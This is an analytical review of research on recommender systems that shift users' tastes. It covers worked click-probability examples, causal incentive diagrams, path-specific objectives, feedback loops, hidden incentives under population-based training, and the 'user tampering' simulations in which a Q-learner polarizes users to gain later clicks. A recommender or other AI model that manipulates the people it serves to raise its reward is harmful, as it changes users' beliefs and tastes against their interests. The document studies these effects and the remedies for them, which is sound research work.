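The comparison with employment fits a recommender only to the extent that the learner makes the choices. An employer is liable for an employee who uses his or her own judgement, and the law needs a special rule for this because the judgement was not the employer's. If engineers choose the weights, read the results of each test and decide what to release, the company is using a tool and is responsible for what the tool does without any special rule. A company that says its algorithm acted on its own is therefore making a claim that its records could contradict. If the claim is true, it raises the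 question of why the company left the algorithm unsupervised.

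## Mathematical models of when changing the user pays

Whether a recommender gains by changing its users depends on how fast they change and how far ahead the learner counts clicks. In an invented example, a user clicks on any item about topic A with probability 0.6, however often the recommender shows that topic. The probability of a click on topic B starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 each time the recommender shows that topic, until it reaches 0.9.

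| Click probability at showing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10, each | Expected clicks in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| B every time, starting at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| B every time, starting at 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.55 |

If B starts at 0.5, showing B ten times gets two more clicks than showing A ten times, but a myopic learner never shows B. It compares 0.6 with 0.5, shows A, and makes the same comparison the next time.

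A learner that counts later clicks compares two sums. If the showings go on without end and the discount factor is γ, then

value of A = 0.6 / (1 − γ)

value of B = [0.5 + 0.1 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)] / (1 − γ)

Each of the four powers of γ represents a permanent increase in B's probability. The two values are equal when the powers add up to 1, at a γ of about 0.52. When γ is higher, the learner shows B. It loses a tenth of a click at the first showing and gains three tenths at every showing from the fifth on. This is steering in Russell's sense, since the learner accepts the early loss only because changing the user brings more clicks later.

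The threshold is low because this user changes implausibly fast. If each showing raised B's probability by only 0.001, B would need 100 showings to catch up with A, and the threshold for γ would rise to roughly 0.99. The result also depends on whether the change lasts. If B fell back to 0.5 every night, a user who looked at three items a day would average 1.8 clicks a day whichever topic the system showed, so steering would gain nothing.

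If B instead starts at 0.65, the myopic learner also picks it, because 0.65 is more than 0.6, and after three showings the user clicks on B with probability 0.9. The learner has changed the user without having any reason to, and by the test of Kenton and colleagues it was not aiming at the change. A far-sighted learner would also show B from the start, so the two systems' logs would be identical.

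Exploration can produce the same result even when B starts behind. If B starts at 0.5 again and the myopic learner is a bandit that picks a topic at random one time in twenty, it shows B about once in every forty showings. Two showings of B are enough to raise it to 0.7, and they take 80 showings in total on average. From then on, the bandit favors B based on immediate clicks alone, as long as its estimates keep up with the changes in the user.

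A myopic recommender therefore has no incentive to change the user but still does so. If exposure increases liking, click maximizers reshape people, and this includes the simplest next-click ranker. For them to do so in order to gain more clicks later, their discount factor must also be high enough given how fast users change. Myopic and far-sighted learners can also lead users to different preferences. A myopic learner strengthens the user's preference for whichever topic is already ahead, even if random showings put it there. Only a far-sighted learner will deliberately accept fewer clicks for a while to move a user toward a topic they initially liked less.

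### Diagrams that show an incentive

Nobody knows these numbers for a real feed, but its engineers may know which variables affect which others. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) showed that knowing this is sometimes enough to tell whether an objective rewards influencing the user. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each diagram has a node for the decision, one or more for utility (the quantity the system tries to maximize), and others for the other relevant variables.

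One example is a recommender that picks a series of posts to get clicks. Its choice of posts affects clicks directly, because some posts are more clickable than others, and indirectly, by influencing the user's opinions. The model has a separate node for the user's earlier opinions, which the recommender cannot change.

The formal test isolates the part of a decision's effect that travels through one variable. Let X be that variable, and let U(X_d) be the utility when X takes the value that decision *d* would give it while nothing else responds to *d*. A system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

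expected value of U(X_d) ≠ expected value of U

When X is the user's opinion, U(X_d) is the number of clicks that the posts actually shown would get if a different set of posts, d, had formed that opinion. If this differs from the number they actually get, influencing opinion is a way of influencing clicks.

Everitt and colleagues proved that such an incentive is possible if and only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. In the example, influenced opinions lie on such a chain and original opinions do not. The incentive cannot exist without a chain, but a chain shows only that some set of numbers in the model would produce it.

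In the two-topic case, a myopic learner's diagram has an arrow from the topic shown to the user's taste but none from taste to the learner's utility, because the taste changes after the only click that counts. The second arrow appears if later clicks count, or if an outer loop keeps the settings that earn the most clicks over a month. But the diagram is the same at a discount factor of 0.3 as at 0.9, although only the second learner gives up clicks to change the user. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives. It also requires knowledge of the causal relationships and works poorly when they change over time.

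Everitt and colleagues also proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. The recommender would gain nothing by changing the user, though it would still gain by picking posts the user already likes. The model's predictions must not reflect the effect of earlier posts, so they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. In the two-topic example, this reward always values B at its starting probability. If B starts at 0.5, the recommender shows A and leaves the user unchanged, but if B starts at 0.65, it shows B and the user's actual probability still rises to 0.9.

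### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned this redesign into a general method. The method is meant for "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. The paper's example is political beliefs, since few people would trust a company to specify which beliefs its users should hold. The method removes the system's incentive to influence those beliefs without specifying what they should be.

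To score an action, the designer imagines taking it while the delicate part develops as it would have done under some default action. Everything else responds normally. In symbols, with *a* for the action, *ā* for the default and Z for the delicate part,

score of *a* = expected return if the system does *a* and Z takes the values it would have had under *ā*

The designer can estimate those values in three ways. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate part tends to develop, or freeze it at its present value. With the user's taste frozen and γ at 0.9, the two-topic learner values B at 5.0 and A at 6.0, so it picks A, whereas an ordinary learner values B at 8.1. The remedy works, but the company loses about a quarter of the discounted clicks.

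A toy experiment shows that a system using this method can still respond to changes in the user. An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1, and the short way earns 10 but someone is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way, but it takes the short way if the person falls in for some other reason. Similarly, a recommender could adapt to a taste that changed because of a friend or a news event, with no incentive to cause such a change itself.

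Farquhar and colleagues then simulated news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever the recommender showed them, and clicks made them more likely to come back. An outer loop regularly copied the best of 20 recommenders over the worst. Switching this loop to a path-specific score reduced the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and all three ways of estimating the default did about equally well. Preferences still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations. An accurate recommender caused more drift than a random one because it showed the same topics more often.

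The method makes people safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. The simulated users lacked this property by design. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be stable, because they already withstand pressure from many directions, but they regard stability as hard to prove. Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) had already raised this problem. If whatever most interests a person also radicalizes them, a recommender will systematically radicalize them even if it has no incentive to. B starting at 0.65 is an example. In reply, researchers who work on the diagrams agreed that a variable can be influenced even when there is no incentive to control it.

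There are also practical obstacles. Beyond a single step, experiments on users cannot measure path-specific effects without further assumptions, because one would have to observe a person who has read a post but has the tastes of someone who has not. Simulation avoids this problem only if the simulated user is realistic. The designer must also observe beliefs or tastes at least in part, draw the causal graph correctly and decide what to treat as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this last step a complicated ethical decision. For example, their own simulation treated preferences as delicate but left the system free to influence loyalty, on the view that a service may earn return visits by being good. Someone worried about compulsive use might want to treat loyalty as delicate too.

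### Feedback loops that need no motive

Drift of this kind does not depend on the learner's goal. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes it in general terms. A number μ represents a user's interest in an item, and the user clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so an interest of 0 means a 50% chance of a click and an interest of 1 means a 73% chance. Seeing the item changes the interest, which changes the chance of the next click. Jiang and colleagues call the interest degenerate if it strays without limit from its starting value.

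To separate the user's part from the recommender's, they first imagined a user who sees the same item over and over. If interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling when it is below, it will eventually pass any bound. If single changes are also limited in size and the average push away from the middle is strong enough, interest never returns. The user's own reactions are enough to cause this, and the recommender affects only how often each item appears.

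To measure that contribution, Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders, each picking five of 100 items for 5,000 rounds. The user's interest in an item rose after a click and fell after a refusal, by an amount that varied between items. The recommender that changed interests fastest knew these amounts and picked the items with the largest, which maximized clicks in the long run. The second fastest knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the five highest, which made it a perfect ranker for the next click. Two bandit algorithms followed, and random choice was slowest. Every recommender except the random one soon showed only five items, which also became the user's strongest interests. Ranking perfectly for the next click was therefore enough to produce the pattern that critics call a filter bubble, though optimizing for long-run clicks changed interests faster.

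A little random error made the next-click ranker worse, because the ranker happened to find items that could hook the user faster. More error slowed the drift. The most reliable remedy was continued exploration combined with a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time. A video site may not meet this growth condition even though people upload all day, because an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, and the number of categories that might interest a person does not grow that fast.

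The measure also exaggerates the speed of degeneration. An interest of 5 already means a click probability above 99%, so further growth hardly affects behaviour, yet it counts fully. Even so, the random recommender's result has a parallel in work on opinions. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites a proof by Hazla and colleagues about people who interpret new material in favour of the views they already hold. If they all see the same randomly chosen content for long enough, the population almost surely polarizes, even though the model includes no personalization or optimization.

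### A well-meaning platform that sees only behaviour

A platform can harm users even if they do not change. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes it will disappear. The platform in their model likewise aims to make its users happy but observes only what they do.

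Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves. After each item, an impulsive "system 1" moves straight on to the next with probability *p*, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise, a reflective "system 2" decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. Each item takes time that would be worth *W* if spent on something else. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account the self-control it will lack once inside.

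A session then has two parts. While system 2 is still interested, the user gets through 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, system 1 may keep the user scrolling for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which only costs time. Together,

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

and the user stays away if the benefit would be negative. For example, let *q* be 0.8, *v* 1.5 and *W* 1. Without moreishness, a session lasts 5 items and is worth 2.5 to the user. At a *p* of 0.5 it lasts 6 items and is worth 1.5. At about 0.71 it lasts 7.5 items and is worth nothing. Beyond that point the user quits altogether. A platform that ran test after test on session length would see steady success followed by a sudden departure, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

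Moreish content can benefit both selves up to a point if it is also more valuable. Suppose *v* rises from 1.5 to 2.5 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, with the other numbers unchanged. The user's benefit is highest, at about 4.0, when *p* is 0.55 and sessions last about 6 items. Sessions are longest, at nearly 12 items, when *p* is 0.87, but the benefit there is again zero. Increasing engagement therefore helps the user until *p* reaches 0.55 and harms them after that, and session lengths alone do not show where this change occurs.

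Kleinberg and colleagues proved that whenever the content best for engagement is worse for the user than other content, it must be more moreish, hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. A long series of instructional videos gives less value per item when one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing the user's benefit. A platform could find out which case applies by surveying people after sessions of different lengths, or by checking whether fewer people come at all while those who come stay longer. It could also insert breaks. If many users leave at a break, system 1 was probably keeping them there.

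The learner in this model can do harm without planning or trying to change anyone. The harm comes from wrongly inferring users' wishes from their behaviour, and predicting that behaviour more accurately would not correct the error. But the result assumes that the reflective self is right about what the user wants, which not every user would accept. It also assumes that users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth to them and that their tastes and habits stay fixed. Kleinberg and colleagues say later models should include habit formation. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) builds on their model to study how much foresight users need to steer the algorithm towards their own interests.

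### What the models assume about users

These results prove that if users respond to content in a certain way, a given objective leads to a given outcome. One consistent counterexample is enough to refute an inference, so a model can show that longer sessions do not prove that users are happier. But most of the conclusions depend on how real people respond, which no model of this kind can establish.

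In the simplest version of Jiang and colleagues' model, a person's next level of interest in an item is (1 + *k*) times the present level plus a constant. If *k* is above 0, interest grows without limit. If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest settles at a fixed level however often the item appears. The same recommender would therefore radicalize a person whose enthusiasm reinforces itself (positive *k*) but bore one who tires of things (negative *k*).

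Other models make different assumptions about how people behave. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), a news reader with confirmation bias uses an aggregator that seeks clicks, and more extreme opinions raise engagement. This provides the link between extremity and clicks that Russell's argument needs. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations and whose opinions drift back to a baseline when they do. It cites surveys in which users reported choosing content strategically. Steering such people benefits the recommender less because it has to keep steering them again.

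A learner may also give up immediate clicks to keep some users longer, without changing anyone's tastes. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) describes two equally common types of user with fixed tastes, each of whom stays until the first item they dislike. One category pleases the two types with probabilities of 0.79 and 0.81. The other pleases one type with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.1. A myopic learner always shows the first category, because 80% of users like the first item they see from it, compared with about 53% for the second. But the second category gets about 9.6 expected likes per user, compared with about 4.0 for the first, because the users who love it stay much longer. A far-sighted learner therefore shows the second category, even though it soon loses nearly half its users. Forgone clicks alone are therefore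 not enough to show the kind of steering that Russell described.

Even a complete model of users would not settle which of their tastes should count. Suppose click probability measures how much the user in the two-topic example enjoys an item. Ten showings of B are then worth 5.0 by the user's initial taste and 9.0 by their final taste, while ten showings of A are worth 6.0 by either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sets out a formal framework for such cases, where a person can value the same event differently before and after their preferences change. It compares eight natural definitions of what a system should aim for when its actions can alter people's preferences. Each may either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

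## Simulations in which the recommender can change its users

The models above give the best policy for users who change in a given way, but they do not show whether an ordinary learning algorithm, which starts with no information about users, would find that policy. A simulation can test this by training several recommenders on programmed users who can change and comparing the policies the recommenders learn.

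### Incentives that a learner can miss

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, start from a recommender whose engineers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can become more accurate by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Krueger et al. call this change in users auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. In a recommender, this can be a change in what people like or in who the users are. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory material may lose its moderate readers, leaving an audience that is easier to predict even though nobody's tastes have changed.

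Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive is present, revealed or pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden from the learner otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it shows the behaviour. Suppose some types of user are easier to predict than others, so that an incentive to drive the rest away is present. A myopic learner's training does not account for how its choices affect who comes back, so the incentive stays hidden from it. An outer loop that compares recommenders over a longer period does account for this and can reveal the incentive. The recommenders may still not pursue it, because working out which posts drive people away may be too hard or because ordinary improvements in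 prediction raise the score more.

The diagrams of Everitt and colleagues show only whether an incentive is present. Further distinctions, such as whether the incentive is hidden or revealed, matter in practice because engineers often rely, knowingly or not, on incentives staying hidden. A change to the training method can reveal one even if the objective stays the same.

### Two tests for a hidden incentive

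A learner that ignores an incentive in a complicated world may be too weak to find it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two worlds simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if its forecast for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number loses all its randomness at the next step. Suppose both have a variance of 1. Forecasting zero for both then gives a total average squared error of 2 per step. A learner that always forecasts slightly more than 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second reduces this to about 1.25. It fails the test to the extent that it makes the numbers easier to predict.

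The other world is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its past self. Its reward depends on its current action and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected one step earlier | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated one step earlier | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the current step by 1/2 and lowers it at the next step by 1. A learner that always defects therefore receives −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates receives 0. Cooperation is the better choice with a discount factor above 0.5, but a learner with a discount factor of 0 should defect. Defection is the intended behaviour in this test because cooperation represents giving up reward now to bring about a change that increases reward later. A supposedly myopic learner fails if it cooperates more than it defects.

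Plain predictors and plain myopic learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel and, after a set number of steps, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes all the learners' learning settings. Although the learners were as myopic as before and had the same rewards, they often failed both tests when the population was large and selection was frequent.

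The outer loop's longer time horizon explains only part of this, since learners also failed when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it tends to be in the row of the table with the higher rewards, and the outer loop copies it. To test the two explanations separately, they used REINFORCE in the outer loop to maximize the total reward between selections. This produced cooperation only when the total covered more than one step.

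To examine the correlation, they ran Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Q-learning with these settings averages the rewards that have followed each action. If both rows of the table count equally, defecting is worth 0 on average and cooperating is worth −1/2. But a learner that tends to repeat its last action mostly gets −1/2 for defecting after it has defected and 0 for cooperating after it has cooperated. Its estimates for the two actions can then end up almost equal, and it goes on cooperating.

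The appendix makes this result look weaker. Q-learning failed to learn to defect in 10 of 30 runs, and only because the experimenters gave it an invented memory of a bad defection and started it in the cooperative state. Otherwise it always learned to defect. The failures persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The experiment therefore shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but not that such failures are common.

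The result for outer loops is more robust, but it applies only partly to a real platform. Population-based training copies learned parameters, which gives it more control than most outer-loop methods, including the Bayesian optimization that Meta uses to tune Explore's settings. Meta's search can favour settings that happen to change users in ways that improve its score, but it cannot develop a ranker for that purpose by repeatedly selecting and copying learned parameters.

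As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which runs as many copies of the world as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. Context swapping brought the results of both tests nearly back to normal, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and selection at every step.

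### A news site with an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, with loyal types arriving more often, and the recommender chooses the top article. The user's interest in that topic rises whatever they click on, and their loyalty changes in proportion to how much the top article interests them. The recommender is a small neural network that trains only on predicting clicks. In 20 trials, the researchers compared 20 learners under population-based training, which selected for accuracy every 10 steps, with 20 learners without it.

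Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users change faster, and users' interests change both faster and more overall. Within a few hundred steps, the site typically served a single type of user.

A more accurate recommender might change users more in any case, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. The selected learners caused less change than the others when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong performers pick up the incentive that the outer loop reveals. At least for weak recommenders, this fits Groff's suspicion that noise would swamp the gains from changing people. We can't tell from this result whether a real ranker would be above or below the threshold, because 60% accuracy in guessing among ten article types has no equivalent on a feed.

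The result held as long as the site began with a roughly even mix of users and that mix changed faster than the users' interests did. In the main experiment, the rate for loyalty was ten times the rate for interests. The extra change therefore appeared when the site lost some users and kept others much faster than anyone's tastes changed, whereas Russell's argument is about changes in tastes.

Context swapping did not help on the news site. Each copy of the site developed its own population, so a recommender that suited one copy could be wrong for the next. Swapping mainly hampered learning when there was no outer loop, and it did not significantly change the drift when there was one. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific score did better on a simulated site with a very similar design.

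### User tampering

These learners were small networks, and any foresight came from the outer loop. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023, first posted in 2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans objected that this setup hardly resembled the reinforcement learning that platforms had begun to adopt. They instead studied a learner whose objective directly includes later clicks.

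They use "user tampering" to mean that a recommender manipulates a user's opinions through its suggestions to increase long-term engagement. Formally, tampering is learnable if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden preferences, that is, if it can affect them and would get more reward by doing so. The recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something other than what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This test is nearly the same as Kenton and colleagues' test.

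The preferences in the definition are hidden because clicks only partly reveal them. In the paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because he saw his friends in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both students, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

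In the simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five users start with different chances of clicking on posts from each source. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance for left-wing posts and 10% for each of the others, while the centrist starts with 40% for centrist posts and 20% for each side. Whenever the recommender shows partisan users a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side rises, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this rule from field research that found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. The recommender isn't given the rule. Its only inputs are how many posts from each source it has shown and how many the user clicked on.

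A Q-learning recommender learned a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist posts, which identified the kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, though these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing posts to the users, who had by then moved further left. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not gain by polarizing the centrist user, so it showed posts that matched that user's initial preferences. The same phases appeared with users it had never met in training, such as an "extremely left" one whose chances of clicking on left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts were 50%, 5% and 5%.

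This sequence can produce more clicks than showing only left-wing posts. Showing the strong left user 30 left-wing posts yields 12 clicks on average if nothing changes. If seven right-wing posts are enough to raise the user to the 75% limit, then eight left-wing posts at the start yield 3.2 clicks, the seven right-wing posts 0.7 and the remaining fifteen left-wing posts 11.25, or about 15 in total. The recommender gives up roughly two clicks in the middle of the session to gain about five later. Among the simulations here, this is the clearest case of the harm that needs something like planning. The designers supplied three sources and a reward for clicks but did not program the sequence, which the recommender learned in training.

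Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then stays with whichever source has done best. It earned similar rewards. They think this makes matters worse, because the learner kept converging on the polarizing strategy although a safer one earned nearly as much. One can also conclude that the gain from tampering was small even in a simulation designed to allow it. A small gain would be harder to detect in noisy data from a real feed, and a company would lose little by giving it up.

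Kasirzadeh and Evans used the simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, but this choice also limits what their result proves. Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and is more practical at industrial scale, might have settled on a safe policy even with a tampering one available. The simulation is therefore closer to a calculation of the best policy in this small world than to a forecast of what a deployed system would learn. They acknowledge that the experiment shows tampering can happen but is less informative about how it would appear in practice. They call for trials with deep learning, longer sessions, more sources and users whose tastes also change for outside reasons.

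They also argue that known remedies for reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its own reward function, do not carry over to recommenders. Several of these remedies require that the hidden quantity the agent might tamper with does not affect what the agent observes next. In a recommender, the hidden quantity is the user's taste and the observations are the user's clicks, so removing the link between them would leave the recommender with nothing to learn from.

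Everitt and colleagues' remedy, a reward based on a model of the user's original tastes, does not need that condition. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that nobody knows how to build a detailed enough model or how to update it. If a user becomes interested in politics because of an event in their life, a system tied to the old model would keep withholding political posts. But if engineers update the model from clicks, it will also absorb the effects of tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest using reinforcement learning only for the parts of a recommender that represent other parties, such as content creators, and not for the part that represents the user.

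### Learning how users change, and penalizing it

In both simulations, the researchers specified how users change, but a company would have to infer this from its logs. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) proposes a way to do so before the company deploys a new recommender.

Carroll and colleagues' method trains a neural network on records of the lists that users saw and the items they chose. Training adjusts the network until the current preferences it estimates from a user's history account for the user's next choice. To forecast how preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed, the network simulates a user's choice from the recommender's first list, adds it to the history, estimates the preferences again and repeats this with each new list. The method needs an assumption about how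 people choose given their preferences, because the logs contain only the choices. The estimates were still nearly as good as possible when the team deliberately made this assumption somewhat wrong.

Forecasting a change in a user's preferences does not show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues name two "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful, and flag whatever departs far from them, rather than trying to define bad changes. One safe shift is no change. The other is the change that would occur if the user saw randomly chosen lists, which they treat as an approximation to life without a recommender. They then score the chosen items by the user's current preferences, by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the user would have had under random lists. An item that appeals only to preferences the recommender has produced does well on the first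 score and badly on the others. The penalized recommenders train on all three scores with equal weight.

Users' preferences in the experiment could point in any direction around a circle, and all began near the same point. Carroll and colleagues made users choose less randomly at certain points of the circle, so that a recommender gained by moving people there. They based preference changes on an economic theory in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient given what they expect to be offered. Each session lasted ten steps, and the scores below are session totals averaged over 1,000 sessions.

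| Score by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Myopic, penalized | Reinforcement learning, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random lists | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning got 31% more engagement than the myopic recommender by driving almost all users to one region of the circle, where they chose items that had no value by their initial tastes. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction but less far, as expected from the models in which users drift even when the recommender has no incentive to move them. With the penalty, reinforcement learning stayed much closer to the safe shifts, but its engagement fell by about 30%, to below that of the unpenalized myopic recommender. Carroll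 and colleagues describe this as slightly lower engagement, but a company that compares versions of its feed by engagement would probably not consider the loss slight.

These figures come from recommenders trained on the true simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained on the learned model instead, the penalized recommender still scored far higher, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. The model estimated these sums at 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the two recommenders correctly but gave the harmful one more than twice its true score. An engineer who checked only whether the estimate passed a fixed threshold might have approved the harmful recommender.

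The random lists are a questionable standard for what is natural, because Hazla and colleagues proved that random content can itself polarize people. Carroll and colleagues consider both of their definitions of safe shifts preliminary and acknowledge that their method will penalize some harmless changes.

### Users played by language models

Newer simulations often use language models instead of hand-written rules to play the users. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys. A language model wrote each shopper's profile from a real purchase history on Amazon. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender offered a list, the shopper picked one item, and the recommender retrained on everyone's choices. Each shopper's profile was scheduled for revision every few cycles, based on their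 choices.

The simulation by Yang and colleagues is closer to an ordinary retrained ranker than the earlier ones are, since its recommenders learn from the next choice and receive no reward for later ones. It compared two conventional recommenders with two generative ones, which write out a code for the item they recommend instead of scoring a list of candidates. The generative recommenders generally kept each shopper's range of items wider and made shoppers' lists grow alike more slowly, and larger models preserved more access to niche items. But the codes they produced still became concentrated over the cycles. How much a loop narrows what people see therefore depends partly on design choices other than the objective. Because the shoppers must choose something from every list, the simulation cannot show whether bored shoppers would have left.

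Polarization also appears in simulations where the recommender does not learn. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026), language models acting as users wrote posts and revised their opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, after reading the posts of others. Fixed rules identified users with contacts or opinions in common and either linked them or showed them each other's posts directly. Opinions ended up further apart and further from neutral than in a network without recommendations, by up to 0.12 on the measures the researchers used. The rules also brought each post to more readers, so some of the difference may come from the larger number of exchanges rather than from who saw which posts.

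Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a bare platform where language models could post, repost and follow one another. Partisan echo chambers formed, a small elite gained most of the influence, and polarized users' posts spread furthest. The researchers tested six remedies, including a chronological feed. None brought more than modest improvement, and some made matters worse. They suspect that these problems arise from how reposting shapes whom people follow.

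Simulations can also reward long-horizon learners for variety. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, a 2026 paper, uses a simulator called KuaiSim in which users get bored and end the session early if they see too much of the same thing. A learner that counts clicks over the whole session, up to 20 interactions, therefore gains by varying what it shows. The learners of Kasirzadeh and Evans also counted clicks over a session, but they learned to provoke users because their simulated users responded to provocation. What a long-horizon recommender learns in simulation therefore depends heavily on the rule for how users respond.

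Engineers can also use simulated users to train recommenders, so errors in a simulation can affect real people. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a recommender that learns from a model's predictions of engagement and tests it over ten turns. The paper calls the model a useful stand-in for reward and "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior". If such a model wrongly predicted that some kind of post made people more responsive, a recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement would learn to show that kind of post, and would then use the same strategy on real users even though it had worked only in simulation.

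### Users built to be changeable

Critics can object that all these recommenders changed their users because the researchers designed simulated users who could be changed. The researchers largely concede the premise. Krueger and colleagues emphasize that the shifts on their news site happen "by construction". Carroll and colleagues chose their set-up so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and add that not every real setting will have this property. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their account of polarization greatly simplified.

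Researchers who use these simulations argue that the comparison between learners does not depend on how realistic the users are. The news site's users change under any recommender, but they changed faster and further when the learner had an outer loop. Carroll and colleagues likewise tested myopic and far-sighted learners on the same users. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) defends simulation on similar grounds, arguing that real applications differ in too many ways at once to isolate the effect of any one difference.

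I find this reply sound for claims about learners but not for claims about platforms.

These simulations show that a learner can find a change in its users that raises its reward without being told to look for one. They leave open whether real users can be changed in this way on a scale that a learner could detect. The simulated users of Carroll and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh and Evans changed within 10 to 30 steps, less than a day's viewing for a typical TikTok user. The learners also chose among only three sources in one case and six kinds of list in the other. Learning is far harder for a feed that draws on millions of posts and serves people who change over months.

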